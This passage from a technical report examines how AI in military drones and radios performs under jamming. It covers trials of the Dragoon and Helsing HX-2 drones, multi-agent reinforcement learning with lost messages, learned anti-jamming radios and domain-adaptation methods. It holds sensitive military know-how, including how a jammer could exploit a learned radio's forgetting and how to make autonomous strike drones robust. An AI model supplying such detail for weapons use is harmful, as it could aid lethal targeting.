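On the last day, Dragoon's drone recognized an M113 armoured personnel carrier and crashed into it. The organizers counted this as a success, although it was the wrong vehicle. Stockman does not say whether the drone had instructions to attack any M113. If it did, its recognition worked and the mistake was in navigation or in choosing between similar vehicles. If it was looking for something else, the recognition model made an error.

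Trent Emeneker, who ran the project, said in *Jammed and confused* (Albon, 2025) that it was too early to explain the failures because jamming and software bugs can interact. An AeroVironment spokesman told Stockman that the trial was a chance to collect data on an experimental version of one of its products. Dragoon's co-founder Jason Douglas acknowledged that the drone needed a lot of work but called the results "huge steps".

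The flights are hard to compare because the jamming was uneven. According to Stockman, the soldiers' jammers hardly affected the operators' signals at first, and some of the equipment was more than ten years old. By the fourth day, the soldiers had learned to use it better. A small quadcopter made by Neros coped best with the jamming, switching radio frequency whenever the soldiers jammed it. Because it succeeded through a better radio link, its performance is not evidence for onboard vision.

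### Helsing's HX-2 in Ukraine

The German company Helsing advertises that its HX-2 strike drone can navigate and find targets with AI. In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that Ukraine had paused further orders after problems at the front, according to *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (Kutielieva and Balachuk, 2026). Bloomberg had seen an internal German military presentation dated 20 November 2025. Kyiv Post adds that Bloomberg had also spoken to five people in Germany and Ukraine who knew how Helsing's drones performed.

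Three other summaries of the Bloomberg story give more detail: The Defense Post's *Ukraine, Germany Pause Further Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Technical Issues*, Militarnyi's *Bloomberg: Ukraine and Germany Suspend HX-2 Drone Orders*, and an article by the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua. All three rely on Bloomberg's reporting, so their agreement is little extra evidence.

Helsing disputes much of Bloomberg's report on its HX-2 drone. The company told Bloomberg that it did not know of the presentation and rejected the claim that many drones failed at take-off, calling the documented share of successful first flights "encouraging". UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine halts German HX-2 drone orders after battlefield failures, Bloomberg reveals* reports that Helsing also expected high accuracy in battle, including under electronic warfare. The Defense Post's *Helsing Disputes Reports Ukraine Paused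 HX-2 Drone Orders* reports that the company objected to the story's reliance on an unverified internal document.

DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) is better evidence on one point, because its reporter was present when a crew tried to fly an HX-2 near Pokrovsk. These are the problems in the Bloomberg and DW accounts, with the cause that each supports:

| Reported problem | Source | Cause shown |
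|---|---|---|
| Only about a quarter of drones launched successfully, partly because of catapult faults | dev.ua | Hardware, at least in part |
| Russian jamming repeatedly cut contact with operators | Militarnyi | Lost link |
| Some drones lacked the parts for AI navigation, target finding and final steering | The Defense Post | Missing equipment |
| The motor did not start at the first attempt | DW | Hardware |
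| The drone had trouble connecting to its ground station | DW | Link fault, reason not given |
| The pilot had difficulty navigating when the sky clouded over | DW | Not established |

None of these clearly shows a model error. The missing parts are particularly important for interpreting the lost links, because onboard vision is supposed to let a drone carry on after losing its operator. A drone without it has no such fallback, so its failure under jamming is not evidence of how well Helsing's models work.

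The cloudy flight is the most likely case of a vision problem. The crew had picked a day with a good forecast, but the sky became overcast and they had to abandon the flight. On a later flight in better weather, which the reporter did not attend, the crew hit a truck and credited the weather. Cloud might have blocked the camera's view or changed the light enough to cause model errors even with the ground visible. The pilot may also have struggled to recognize the terrain. Distinguishing these explanations would require recordings from the camera and the navigation software.

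The crew's commander told DW that the HX-2 can find targets by itself and continues without help once the pilot confirms one. It cannot tell whether a target has already been destroyed, a weakness it shares with the Maven networks that Manson described. The commander also said that electronic warfare can still disrupt the HX-2, as it can most drones.

Helsing told DW that the HX-2 had not yet flown enough at the front for a fundamental assessment, and that engineers were adapting it to Russia's changing electronic warfare. Helsing did not answer a question about the hit rate.

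### Claims that onboard AI raises success rates

Final steering by camera plausibly helps. A drone that would otherwise miss when its link fails at 300 metres can carry on to the target, and in The Fourth Law's demonstration the basic technique worked on a car in an open field. Measured gains in battle are much harder to find, and most of the available figures come from people with an interest in the drones' success.

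In 2025, Ukraine's defence ministry reported another figure for Avengers, a system that searches drone video for military equipment. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* (2026) repeats it.

| Claim | Who made it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI "can make you 10,000 times more effective" | Head of The Fourth Law, to NPR | Any data, or a definition of effective |
| Helsing's older HF-1 has hit more than 50% of targets near Pokrovsk | Senior sergeant in a unit that used it, to DW | Number of flights, conditions, hit rate without AI |
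| Long-range drones with AI strike within metres despite jamming | Unnamed source, quoted by York | Number of flights and misses |
| Avengers identifies about 70% of enemy equipment in video | Defence ministry, in UNITED24 Media | Test conditions, false-alarm rate |

The 10,000-fold claim cannot refer to the hit rate unless fewer than one drone in 10,000 hit its target before. The HF-1 figure is more believable because the sergeant also admitted problems that would be awkward in a sales pitch. He said that the drone did poorly at first and improved after Helsing responded to the unit's complaints. But improved hardware, better radio links and more experienced crews could all have contributed, so the figure cannot be credited to AI alone. It is also imprecise if it comes from only a few flights. With 11 hits in 20, for example, the true rate could be between about 32% and 77%.

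Success rates also depend heavily on which drones one counts. Suppose a unit prepares 100 drones, of which 80 take off, 60 reach the target area, 40 lock on and 30 hit. The hit rate is 75% among the drones that locked on, but 30% among all those prepared. A commander deciding how many drones to order needs the second figure, although a company that sells tracking software will prefer the first. If only a quarter of the drones take off, as in the disputed HX-2 report, even a perfect vision system cannot raise the second figure above 25%.

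Weather has a similar effect. DW's crew chose its day by wind, rain and cloud, which is sensible when drones are scarce. But a hit rate measured only on such days will overstate how often a force hits its targets if it also has to fight in fog and snow.

In a fair test, crews would fly the same type of drone against the same targets and jamming, with its vision software switched on and off in random order, and testers would count every drone the crews prepared. Reliably detecting a rise in the hit rate from 30% to 50% would take about 90 flights with the software on and 90 with it off. That is a small number for a country that makes four million drones a year, according to what Manson told Hendrix.

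## Learned control and teamwork over broken links

A model that acts partly determines its own inputs, unlike a classifier, whose error on one signal does not change the next. When a drone turns the wrong way, its next camera frame shows different ground, and its next move starts from a place it should not be in.

Such a model follows a rule called a policy. At each time step t, a policy takes an observation o_t and assigns a probability to each possible action a_t, written π(a_t | o_t). The action changes the world, which then produces the next observation. A policy trained by reinforcement learning practises in the situations its own actions lead to under training conditions. If jamming changes its observations, it may act differently and reach situations it never practised in.

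A policy that makes a mistake in one of every 1,000 familiar steps averages 0.1 wrong steps per 100-step mission if its mistakes don't affect later steps. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the drone somewhere so unfamiliar that every later action is also wrong, and the average rises to about 1/1,000 × 100²/2, or five wrong steps. If the policy recovers within three steps, the average is about 0.3, so practice at recovering can matter as much as a low error rate.

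### Acting on old information

Delay can cause trouble even if every message is accurate when sent. Suppose a drone has been flying 10 metres out of its place in a formation, and at each step it corrects 80% of the last error reported to it. If x is the error and reports arrive d steps late, then

x_(t+1) = x_t − 0.8 x_(t−d)

With current reports, the error falls to 2 metres, then 0.4. With reports one step late, the drone overshoots by up to 7.6 metres before it settles. With reports two steps late, it is 15.6 metres off on the far side after four steps and 21.5 on the original side after eight, and the swings keep growing.

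Correcting only 50% of the error would keep the drone stable even with the two-step delay. But training with instant reports favors the 80% correction, which works better when there is no delay. The resulting failure is due to distribution shift, since the late reports still contain enough information for a different policy to succeed.

### Teams trained with perfect links

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents together to earn a shared reward. Each agent sees only its surroundings, so the agents learn to send each other messages. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction*, trained teams to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II with every message delivered. They then dropped 90% of messages at random and played 1,000 battles with each way of handling the gaps. These are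 the win rates:

| Battle | All messages arrive | No messages arrive | 90% lost, gaps ignored | 90% lost, last message reused | 90% lost, gaps predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight identical units | 81.8% | 51.6% | 74.3% | 76.3% | 79.2% |
| Five units of two types | 80.8% | 50.6% | 61.9% | 61.4% | 79.3% |
| Three units against three | 93.0% | 70.9% | 81.4% | 74.0% | 91.6% |
| Five units against six | 39.3% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 0.5% | 30.1% |
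| Six units, "corridor" map | 57.9% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 16.5% | 52.5% |

In the five-against-six battle, reusing old messages was worse than having none. The policy had only received fresh messages, so it presumably treated a teammate's old situation as the current one.

The last column shows results with a small added network that predicts each missing message from earlier ones and from those that still arrive. The original policies stay unchanged. In the corridor battle, ignoring the gaps lowered performance by 44.4 percentage points. Prediction recovered 39 of those points from the same surviving messages, so most of the loss was avoidable.

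The predictor also changes what the team does, which creates a further shift. Hu and colleagues first trained it on battles with perfect communication, from which they later deleted messages. They then trained it on battles in which the team was already relying on its predictions. Without this second stage, the corridor win rate was about five points lower. Retraining the policies was not an easy alternative. When the researchers briefly retrained them together with two older predictors, the teams won at most 1% of battles.

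Agents' performance over broken links also depends on what their predictor learns to get right. Kafadar, Özaltun and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss*, gave more weight in training to moments when the agents' actions turned out better than expected. In one simulated task, one agent knows the target's position but not its own, and the other knows both agents' positions but not the target's. With a standard predictor, the average score (closer to zero is better) fell from −24.4 with full communication to −102.6 with none. With the weighted predictor, it fell only to −37.5.

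Performance on two of the five tasks barely fell without communication, even with the standard predictor. In one of them, a "listener" cannot see its goal and depends on a "speaker" to describe it. A predictor cannot infer a goal it has no information about, so the policy may have gained little from the messages even when they arrived. A team's score under jamming is hard to interpret without checking how much the team needed its links.

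### Training with random loss

Another remedy is to drop messages during training. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) compares several drop rates in simple simulated games. In the harshest test, the chance of losing a message depended on the distance between agents, and very few messages got through. These are the average scores in two of the games, where higher is better:

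| Messages during training | Chase game, all arrive | Chase game, heavy loss | Deception game, all arrive | Deception game, heavy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All delivered | 75.9 | 1.5 | −6.7 | −45.3 |
| 20% dropped | 70.3 | 68.7 | −6.8 | −27.3 |
| 50% dropped | 65.9 | 66.3 | −6.6 | −7.7 |
| 80% dropped | 72.1 | 71.4 | −6.7 | −6.8 |
| None | 5.2 | 71.2 | −75.5 | −7.8 |

Training with 20% of messages dropped prepared the team for heavy message loss in the chase game but not in the deception game. In the chase game, scores varied between episodes by about as much as their averages, so the small differences between those averages mean little.

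In the last row, a team trained without messages scored 71.2 in the chase game under heavy loss, so good play hardly required messages. Distribution shift therefore caused almost all of the collapse from 75.9 to 1.5. The team trained without messages also failed when messages did arrive, apparently because it had never learned to handle them. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) describes this team as the weakest in every test, but its own results contradict this.

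The paper's new method adds rewards for relying on good messages and disregarding lost ones. It scored 138.0 in the chase game under heavy loss and 134.7 with perfect links, so most of its advantage over the other methods has little to do with robustness. Training it on the same kind of loss as in the test usually raised its score. In a third game, under medium loss, the score rose from −127.6 to −98.0. This beat even the −129.4 it had scored with perfect links after ordinary random-loss training, so something besides matching the training loss to the test loss must have helped.

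### Why a jammer differs from random loss

Independent random loss rarely produces long silences. Suppose teammates exchange ten messages a second. If 20% are lost at random, the chance of losing any given ten in a row is about one in ten million. Even with 90% loss, only about one gap in 34,000 lasts 100 messages or more, which is at least ten seconds. A jammer that cuts a link for five minutes removes 3,000 messages in a row.

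Hu and colleagues also tested losses that came in bursts, and their predictor still worked. But the bursts made the average gap only 1.43 times longer, or about 14 messages instead of 10 at 90% loss. Bursts did little harm in the chase and deception games either, and the paper suggests that the bursts may have been too short, or the 25-step episodes too brief, to show an effect. Kafadar and colleagues tested only independent losses and left losses correlated over time to future work.

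After a minute without contact, a teammate flying at 20 metres per second can be anywhere within 1.2 km of its last known position. A predictor can narrow that area only if the teammate behaves predictably.

Random loss also spreads the damage across the team. With six agents and 90% message loss, each agent has a 41% chance of hearing from at least one teammate at any step and a 99.5% chance over ten steps. A jammer close to one drone, however, can block all five of that drone's incoming links at once. *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (2026) warns that losing a drone that relays messages can split a swarm in two. It adds that swarms coordinating without messages are immune to this kind of jamming but work together less efficiently.

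An opponent also has reason to put jammers near what it is defending, so links tend to fail just as the team reaches its target. Random communication loss in training doesn't reproduce this pattern. More realistic training would place simulated jammers on the map, let them cut every link within range, and keep some on for the whole mission.

### Radios that learn to avoid jamming

A radio can also use reinforcement learning to protect the link itself. It chooses a channel for each transmission and earns a reward when the message gets through. *Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting in Jamming Mitigation* (Davaslioglu, Kompella and colleagues, 2024) describes such a policy, trained in simulation against a jammer that swept through four channels in order. The policy soon picked a clear channel more than 95% of the time.

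That success is weak evidence that the policy would work against other jammers. Suppose the sweep runs upwards, and the policy has learned to move to the channel just below the one being jammed, which the jammer has just left. If the jammer reverses direction, it will move to that same channel every time and hit every transmission. A radio hopping at random would be hit only a quarter of the time. The policy's only input is which channels are busy now, and that is the same whichever way the jammer is sweeping. The same observation now requires a different action, so this is concept shift.

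Davaslioglu and colleagues then switched to a jammer that spread its power unevenly over several channels. In two of the ten steps of its pattern, no channel is completely clear, so even a perfect policy would meet some interference. Retraining the policy on the new pattern also made it forget the old one, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. An opponent could exploit this by returning to an earlier pattern. To limit forgetting, the team froze the network weights that matter most for each old jammer and trained only the rest on the new one. They report that this greatly reduces the problem.

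Some policies lack the inputs needed to counter a different jammer. In *Deep Q-Network Based Resilient Drone Communication* (2026), a simulated drone radio learned to evade a jammer whose next channel depended only on its current one. Cutting the jammer's relative power by more than half raised the success rate by only 1%, so predictability mattered far more than power. But the network's only input is the current channel. If a jammer's next move depended on its last two channels, more training could not make up for the missing history. The paper acknowledges testing only one type of jammer.

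#### Learning during the fight

A radio can instead keep learning while in use, but it has to learn faster than the jammer changes. If learning a new pattern takes 1,000 transmissions and the jammer changes every 500, the radio never catches up. In *Fast Adaptive Anti-Jamming Channel Access via Deep Q Learning*, Zhang, Wu and Hu (2025) simulated a jammer that also learned. They trained the radio both to choose a channel and to predict how busy each one would be, which cut the training it needed by up to 70%. In the example, a 70% cut would let the radio learn the pattern in 300 transmissions, 200 before the jammer's next change.

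The simulation assumes that the receiver can always tell the transmitter, over a separate control link, which channel to use. The jammer listens to this link to find out whether its attacks are working, but does not jam it. A real opponent might jam it, and the receiver could then choose the right channel but be unable to tell the transmitter.

*Model-Adaptive and Risk-Constrained Frequency Hopping Against Predictive Jammers* (Chen and Zhou, 2026) combines two learners. One pools experience from all conditions, and the other keeps a separate model for each. The radio adjusts how much it relies on each learner as results come in. In simulations where conditions switched visibly, the combination kept 95.5% of the benefit of separate models.

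Their method can also limit the chance of being hit. If p(k) is the probability of choosing channel k and h(k) the probability that the jammer attacks it, the radio keeps Σ p(k) h(k) below a set limit. Against a jammer that attacks two of ten channels, random hopping is hit 20% of the time, so a useful limit would be lower. But the radio is given the correct attack probabilities before each choice. In the field it would have to estimate them, and if the jammer changed its attack pattern, those estimates could become wrong without the radio detecting the change.

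All these anti-jamming results come from simulation. Elliott, Metcalf and Habibi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Spectrum Sharing*, used over-the-air recordings to train radars to share a busy band and tested them on parts of the recordings left out of training, but they did not study jamming. Recorded transmitters cannot react to the radar, so a jammer that follows the radar from channel to channel has to be simulated or transmitted live.

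### Switching policies under attack

If no single policy works against every attack, a drone could carry several and switch between them. *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction* (Panda and Guo, 2025) tested this in simulation. The drone had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles, whose positions it received by radio broadcast. It carried one ordinary policy and four trained while an adversary controlled 10% to 40% of each action.

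The switching method keeps a running estimate of how well each policy copes with the attack. A policy counts as coping well if the attack barely changes its predictions of future reward. For each policy, the method draws a random value from the range of plausible estimates, then uses the policy with the highest value. It gives old evidence less weight, so it can change its choice when the attack changes. Switching can't do better than the best available policy at each moment, so it will not help against an attack that defeats all five policies.

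Panda and Guo report an average reward 50% higher than that of existing methods and about 5% more conflict-free flights than the strongest of them. With 100 test flights per setting, 5% is at most five flights, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The attacks in these tests do not represent jamming. The main one is an adversarial perturbation of the policy's inputs, calculated with full knowledge of its neural network. The other is called spoofing, but it only adds a random error of 0.04 to 0.06 units to the drone's position. That is a few per cent of the drone's 1.5-unit safety radius, on a flight of about 13 units. Real spoofing at Jammertest shifted a receiver's reported position by more than 250 km.

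The simulation contains no jammer, radio link or satellite receiver. Jamming could freeze the drone's position reading or stop the obstacle broadcasts, but the tests include neither failure. The study therefore covers only small, deliberate errors in a policy's inputs and doesn't show whether switching would help a drone under electronic attack.

### Damaged video and unreachable servers

Some drones send video to a recognition model on the ground instead of running one on board. Jamming can then corrupt the model's input even when the camera works. To save bandwidth, video software sends a complete picture only occasionally and otherwise sends the changes since the previous frame, so a lost packet can corrupt the video until the next complete picture arrives.

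Suppose a drone sends 25 frames a second, with ten packets per frame and a complete picture every two seconds. If 1% of packets are lost at random and not resent, about 90% of frames receive all their own packets. But most of those frames build on an earlier damaged one, so only about 19% of all frames are undamaged. Sending complete pictures more often would help but uses more bandwidth, which is scarce on a jammed link.

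Whether training can fix the resulting errors depends on what the damage removed. Smears and blocky edges around a vehicle 100 pixels long are mostly distribution shift, and a network trained on similar damage may learn to ignore them. Heavy compression may erase a vehicle four pixels long. If the receiver fills a gap by repeating the last good frame, the network can correctly recognize a vehicle that has since driven away, and a policy that steers by that result will aim at the wrong place.

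Developers can produce training data for this shift at low cost by compressing clean, labeled video, deleting packets and keeping the original labels. A network trained on the damaged video then serves as the in-domain reference. The deleted packets should include long bursts, for the same reason as in team training.

If the link fails completely, the remote model receives nothing and its accuracy is irrelevant. Suppose a large model on a server finds 90% of targets, a smaller one on the drone finds 70%, and the link works 60% of the time. The server alone then finds 54% of targets, fewer than the onboard model. It would find more than the onboard model only if the link worked more than about 78% of the time. Using the server when the link works and the onboard model otherwise finds 82%.

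A slow link can be almost as bad as a broken one. A 1-megabit image takes a tenth of a second to send at 10 megabits per second, but two seconds if jamming cuts the rate to 0.5. A vehicle moving at 15 metres per second covers 30 metres in those two seconds. Testers should therefore count an answer as correct only if it arrives in time to act on.

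## Adapting models to new conditions

When distribution shift makes a model perform badly under jamming, its developers can often improve it, but their options depend on what data they have from the target domain. They may have none, only unlabelled recordings, a few labelled examples, or a stream of signals that arrives while the model is in use.

In their overview of wireless processing, Wang and colleagues distinguish robustness from adaptivity. A robust system keeps one fixed design that tolerates a range of conditions, while an adaptive system changes in response to new observations and so needs current information and spare computing power. Both may be scarce on the first day of a war, so a force has to rely at first on whatever robustness developers built into its systems.

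### Training without target data

Augmentation takes the least effort. It makes random changes to labelled source examples and keeps the labels. For a modulation classifier, software can rotate the constellation, shift the frequency, stretch the signal slightly in time, or add noise and simulated jamming. One recording of a QPSK signal then yields thousands of different examples, all correctly labelled QPSK. A simulator can introduce the same kinds of variation as it generates the signal. Scholl's shortwave networks and Camus's radar networks both did well with simulated data that was varied but not especially realistic.

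Developers who alter training data have to preserve the signal features that the model uses to predict the label. Random amplifier distortion suits a modulation classifier, but it would hide the small hardware flaws that a fingerprinting network uses to identify transmitters.

Augmentation picks conditions at random, while worst-case training concentrates on the hardest ones. Distributionally robust optimization is the compromise between average-case and worst-case training, guarding only against distributions P within a distance r of the training distribution P_S:

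min over θ of [ max over P with d(P, P_S) ≤ r of the average loss of θ under P ]

Here d is usually the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the examples in one distribution to turn it into the other. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, derive a limit on how much worse the resulting model can do in the target domain than the best possible one:

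excess target loss ≤ L × D(r) + C(r) + remainder

L is the maximum rate at which the loss can change as an input changes. D(r) is the distance from the target distribution to the nearest distribution the model was trained to handle. If the target is 5 units from the source and r is 3, D(r) is 2, whereas with ordinary training the distance is 5. C(r) is the performance given up for caution, and it grows with r.

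Li and colleagues note that reliable learning is generally impossible if the shift could be anything, so developers need outside information to choose r. They find that distributionally robust optimization has the advantage when the size of the shift is known but its direction is not. An intelligence estimate of an opponent's jamming power might provide a rough size even if nobody knows the waveforms.

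When the direction of a shift is known but its size is badly underestimated, robust satisficing can do better. This method sets an acceptable loss in training conditions, then minimizes how quickly the loss can grow as conditions move away from those in training. The tests of both methods used stock-ordering problems, so it is unclear whether the same ranking holds for radio.

### Aligning features with unlabelled recordings

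A listening post can record thousands of jammed transmissions in an afternoon, even if the modulation of each one is unknown. Unsupervised domain adaptation needs no target labels, so it can train a model on these recordings together with the labelled source data.

Most such methods work on features, the numbers that a network's early layers compute from the input. These layers form the feature extractor, and the final layers form a classifier that picks a modulation from the features. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, a classifier trained on source labels may also work on the target. Training therefore minimizes two losses at once:

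L_total = L_source + λ L_align

L_source measures errors on labelled source examples, L_align measures how much the two domains' features differ, and λ sets the balance between them. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training on the source examples.

#### Covariance matching

A simple choice for L_align compares how the features vary and how they vary together. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, use

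L_align = ‖C_S − C_T‖² / 4d²

where C_S and C_T are the covariance matrices of the source and target features, d is the number of features, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared differences between matching entries.

At each training step, the same feature extractor processes a batch of labelled source signals and a batch of unlabelled target signals. The software calculates a covariance matrix for each batch and compares them. Suppose there are two features, each with a variance of 1 in the source batch, and their covariance is 0.5. In the jammed target batch, the variances are 3 and 1 and the covariance is 0.1. The squared differences between the matrices add up to 2² + 0.4² + 0.4² = 4.32, and dividing by 16 gives a loss of 0.27. The software adds λ times this loss to the classification loss and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total.

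If training minimized only L_align, the extractor could learn to give every signal the same features. Both covariance matrices would then be zero and the domains would match perfectly, but no classifier could tell the modulations apart. The classification loss prevents this. Sun and Saenko set λ so that the two losses were about equal at the end of training.

Covariance matching also does not align feature averages. If jamming adds 5 to one feature of every signal, the covariance stays the same, but the classifier now receives values far from those it trained on. On a standard test with photographs of office objects, the method raised average accuracy across six shifts from 70.1% to 72.1%, and the largest gain on a single shift was almost five points.

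#### Adversarial alignment

In domain-adversarial training, a network learns its own measure of the difference between domains. "Adversarial" refers to competition between two parts of the network, not to an enemy.

The method adds a discriminator, a small classifier that looks at the features and estimates whether a signal came from the source or the target. The discriminator trains to get this right, while the feature extractor trains to make it get this wrong. If the discriminator ends up doing no better than chance, the features contain little that it can use to separate the domains. Meanwhile, the main classifier trains on source labels as usual, which forces the extractor to keep information about modulation. The full objective is

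min over extractor and classifier, max over discriminator, of [ L_source − λ L_domain ]

where L_domain is the discriminator's loss.

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) trains all three parts together by placing a gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the discriminator. Networks learn by passing gradients backwards, which show how each weight affects the loss. The reversal layer leaves the features unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass. Suppose the gradient for one feature is 0.3, so lowering that feature would help the discriminator. If λ is 0.5, the extractor receives −0.15 and adjusts its weights to raise the feature instead.

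### Why aligned features can carry wrong labels

The usual justification for alignment is a result by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a classifier h that chooses between two labels, it limits the error rate in the target domain:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ*

ε_S(h) is the error rate in the source domain. To find ½ d(S, T), take any two classifiers of the same type as h and compare how often they disagree in each domain. The largest such difference, over all pairs, is ½ d(S, T). The last term, λ*, is unrelated to the training weight λ. It is the lowest sum of source and target error rates that any single classifier of this type could achieve. A further term for sampling error shrinks as the number of recordings grows.

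To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ*. In the target domain, the error rate of h is at most that of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree. This disagreement rate exceeds the one in the source domain by at most ½ d(S, T). In the source domain, they can disagree only when at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

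The target error is at most the sum of the source error ε_S, half the divergence d between the source and target data, and λ*, the lowest combined error that a single classifier can achieve on both. If ε_S is 2%, ½ d is 10% and λ* is 3%, the target error is at most 15%. If ½ d is 60%, the limit rises to 65%, which is too high to be useful. Training on source labels reduces ε_S, and alignment tries to reduce d. Neither controls λ*, which can't be measured without target labels. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) points out that alignment can even increase λ*, because it changes the features available to the classifier.

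Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give a numerical example of this. Two jamming monitors could produce the numbers in their example. Suppose monitor A reports received power on a scale from −1 to 0, and readings above −0.5 mean jamming. Monitor B reports its receiver's gain on a scale from 1 to 2. The receiver lowers its gain under jamming, so readings below 1.5 mean jamming. Classifying any reading between −0.5 and 1.5 as jamming works for both monitors.

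Now suppose alignment adds 1 to A's readings and subtracts 1 from B's. If each monitor's readings were evenly spread, both sets now run evenly from 0 to 1 and match. But jamming is in the upper half of A's range and the lower half of B's, so a detector that is always right on A will always be wrong on B. Alignment has raised λ* from 0 to 1, the worst possible value.

The same thing can happen with modulations. If alignment maps jammed QPSK signals to where unjammed 16-QAM signals were, and jammed 16-QAM signals to where unjammed QPSK signals were, the overall distributions can match even though the classifier mislabels both.

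#### When jamming becomes more common

Aligning features also causes errors when class frequencies differ between the domains. Suppose 5% of the training data is jammed but 50% of the field data is. If the features match perfectly, the detector must raise alarms at the same rate in both domains. At a 5% rate, it would miss jamming in at least 45% of all field samples, and at a 50% rate, it would raise false alarms on at least 45% of training samples. For any rate in between, the error rates in the two domains add up to at least 45%.

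Zhao and colleagues prove a more general limit that also covers imperfect alignment and gives about 10% in this example. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) similarly concludes that better alignment increases the combined error when class frequencies differ. One remedy is to weight the source examples to match the target's class frequencies, but a unit must first estimate them. This is a particular concern for the highway GNSS data on which Heublein and colleagues benchmarked 24 adaptation methods, because jamming there was extremely rare.

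Zhao and colleagues also tested adversarial alignment on images of handwritten and printed digits. Accuracy on the target images rose quickly, peaked within about ten iterations, and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source images kept rising. A developer with no target labels would not have seen the peak and could easily have trained past it.

### Five methods on simulated and over-the-air signals

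In *Signal Classification Recovery Across Domains Using Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Ali, Li and Zhang (2025) measured how much alignment helps a modulation classifier. They used four modulations, so guessing would be right 25% of the time: BPSK, QPSK, 8APSK (eight constellation points on rings) and 16-QAM. Each example had 4,096 IQ samples. They sent the over-the-air signals between two programmable radios placed side by side.

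Five adaptation methods were tested on the same type of network. CORAL matches the covariances of features from the original (source) and new (target) conditions. DANN trains the feature extractor so that a discriminator cannot separate source features from target features. JAN compares source and target features at several layers at once. MCD trains two classifiers to disagree about target signals, then adjusts the extractor until they agree. STAR draws many slightly different classifiers at random and penalizes disagreement among them.

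In one test, both domains were simulated. The network trained on labelled signals at 22 dB and had to adapt to noisier ones. In another, it adapted from simulated to over-the-air signals with the same nominal SNR. Because the researchers also trained networks on labelled target data, one can calculate the share of the loss that adaptation recovered:

share recovered = (adapted − baseline) / (in-domain reference − baseline)

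| Test | SNR | No adaptation | Best of five methods | In-domain reference | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, from 22 dB | 2 dB | 25.0% | 33.7% | 73.8% | 18% |
| Simulated, from 22 dB | 6 dB | 25.5% | 33.6% | 89.3% | 13% |
| Simulated, from 22 dB | 10 dB | 25.4% | 62.5% | 93.7% | 54% |
| Simulated, from 22 dB | 14 dB | 50.5% | 96.4% | 98.0% | 97% |
| Simulated, from 22 dB | 18 dB | 96.2% | 99.7% | 97.3% | Gap too small |
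| Simulated to over-the-air | 2 dB | 25.9% | 27.2% | 32.7% | 19% |
| Simulated to over-the-air | 6 dB | 37.4% | 37.0% | 79.4% | None |
| Simulated to over-the-air | 10 dB | 34.6% | 46.3% | 95.7% | 19% |
| Simulated to over-the-air | 14 dB | 55.9% | 91.7% | 93.1% | 96% |
| Simulated to over-the-air | 18 dB | 48.9% | 87.2% | 88.9% | 96% |

Adaptation recovered nearly all of the loss at 14 dB but much less in heavier noise. Over the air at 6 dB, all five methods did slightly worse than no adaptation. A network trained on labelled signals at that noise level reached 79.4%, so the signals still held plenty of information that alignment failed to use. Differences in class proportions cannot explain this failure, because every modulation was equally common.

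The result at 2 dB over the air has a different cause. Even a network trained on labelled 2 dB signals was right only 32.7% of the time, less than eight percentage points better than guessing. Matching that accuracy through adaptation would have gained about seven points, so most of the information was already lost to this network.

Simulated signals with the same 2 dB label were much easier, with a reference score of 73.8%. The labels record only the noise the researchers added in software, while the real link added its own noise and distortion. The researchers also did not correct for differences between the two radios' oscillators and clocks. A receiver that corrected for these differences might make some of the real signals readable again.

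#### Choosing a method without labels

The shares in the table are optimistic because they use the best method at each noise level, and identifying that method requires target labels. In the over-the-air test at 14 dB, the five methods scored between 56.6% and 91.7%. Their average of 74.0% represents a recovery of about 48% of the loss, half of what the best method recovered.

STAR would have been a good choice at 14 and 18 dB, but at 6 dB it scored five points below the unadapted network. DANN's results also varied widely from one training run to the next. At 18 dB over the air it averaged 48.8%, with a standard deviation of about 18 points and a best run of 76.8%, so a unit that trained it only once could have got a result far from that average.

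Ali and colleagues also changed the noise level and the type of signal together, which is closer to real use. Training on simulated signals at 14 or 18 dB gave the best results. Networks trained at 22 dB reached only about 60% after adaptation, and those trained at 2 or 6 dB hardly improved.

None of the networks was trained on a mixture of noise levels, although this is easy to do in simulation and requires no target data. A careful developer would therefore deploy a stronger model than the unadapted baseline, and adaptation might improve that model less. The tests also include no jamming, so they show how well alignment works with extra noise and real hardware, but not against an opponent's waveforms.

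#### Better source data or better adaptation

More recent results allow a rough comparison between broader training data and adaptation. In *DKDNet*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built simulated datasets of 11 modulations with increasingly severe reflections and other distortions. Their method combines adversarial alignment with three descriptions of each signal: its IQ samples, its amplitude and phase, and its autocorrelation, which measures how closely the signal resembles delayed copies of itself.

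| Training signals | Test signals | No adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | Severe fading, no direct path | 35.4% | 43.4% |
| Mild fading, direct path | Severe fading, no direct path | 49.0% | 52.3% |
| Noise only | Severe fading, direct path | 35.9% | 44.9% |
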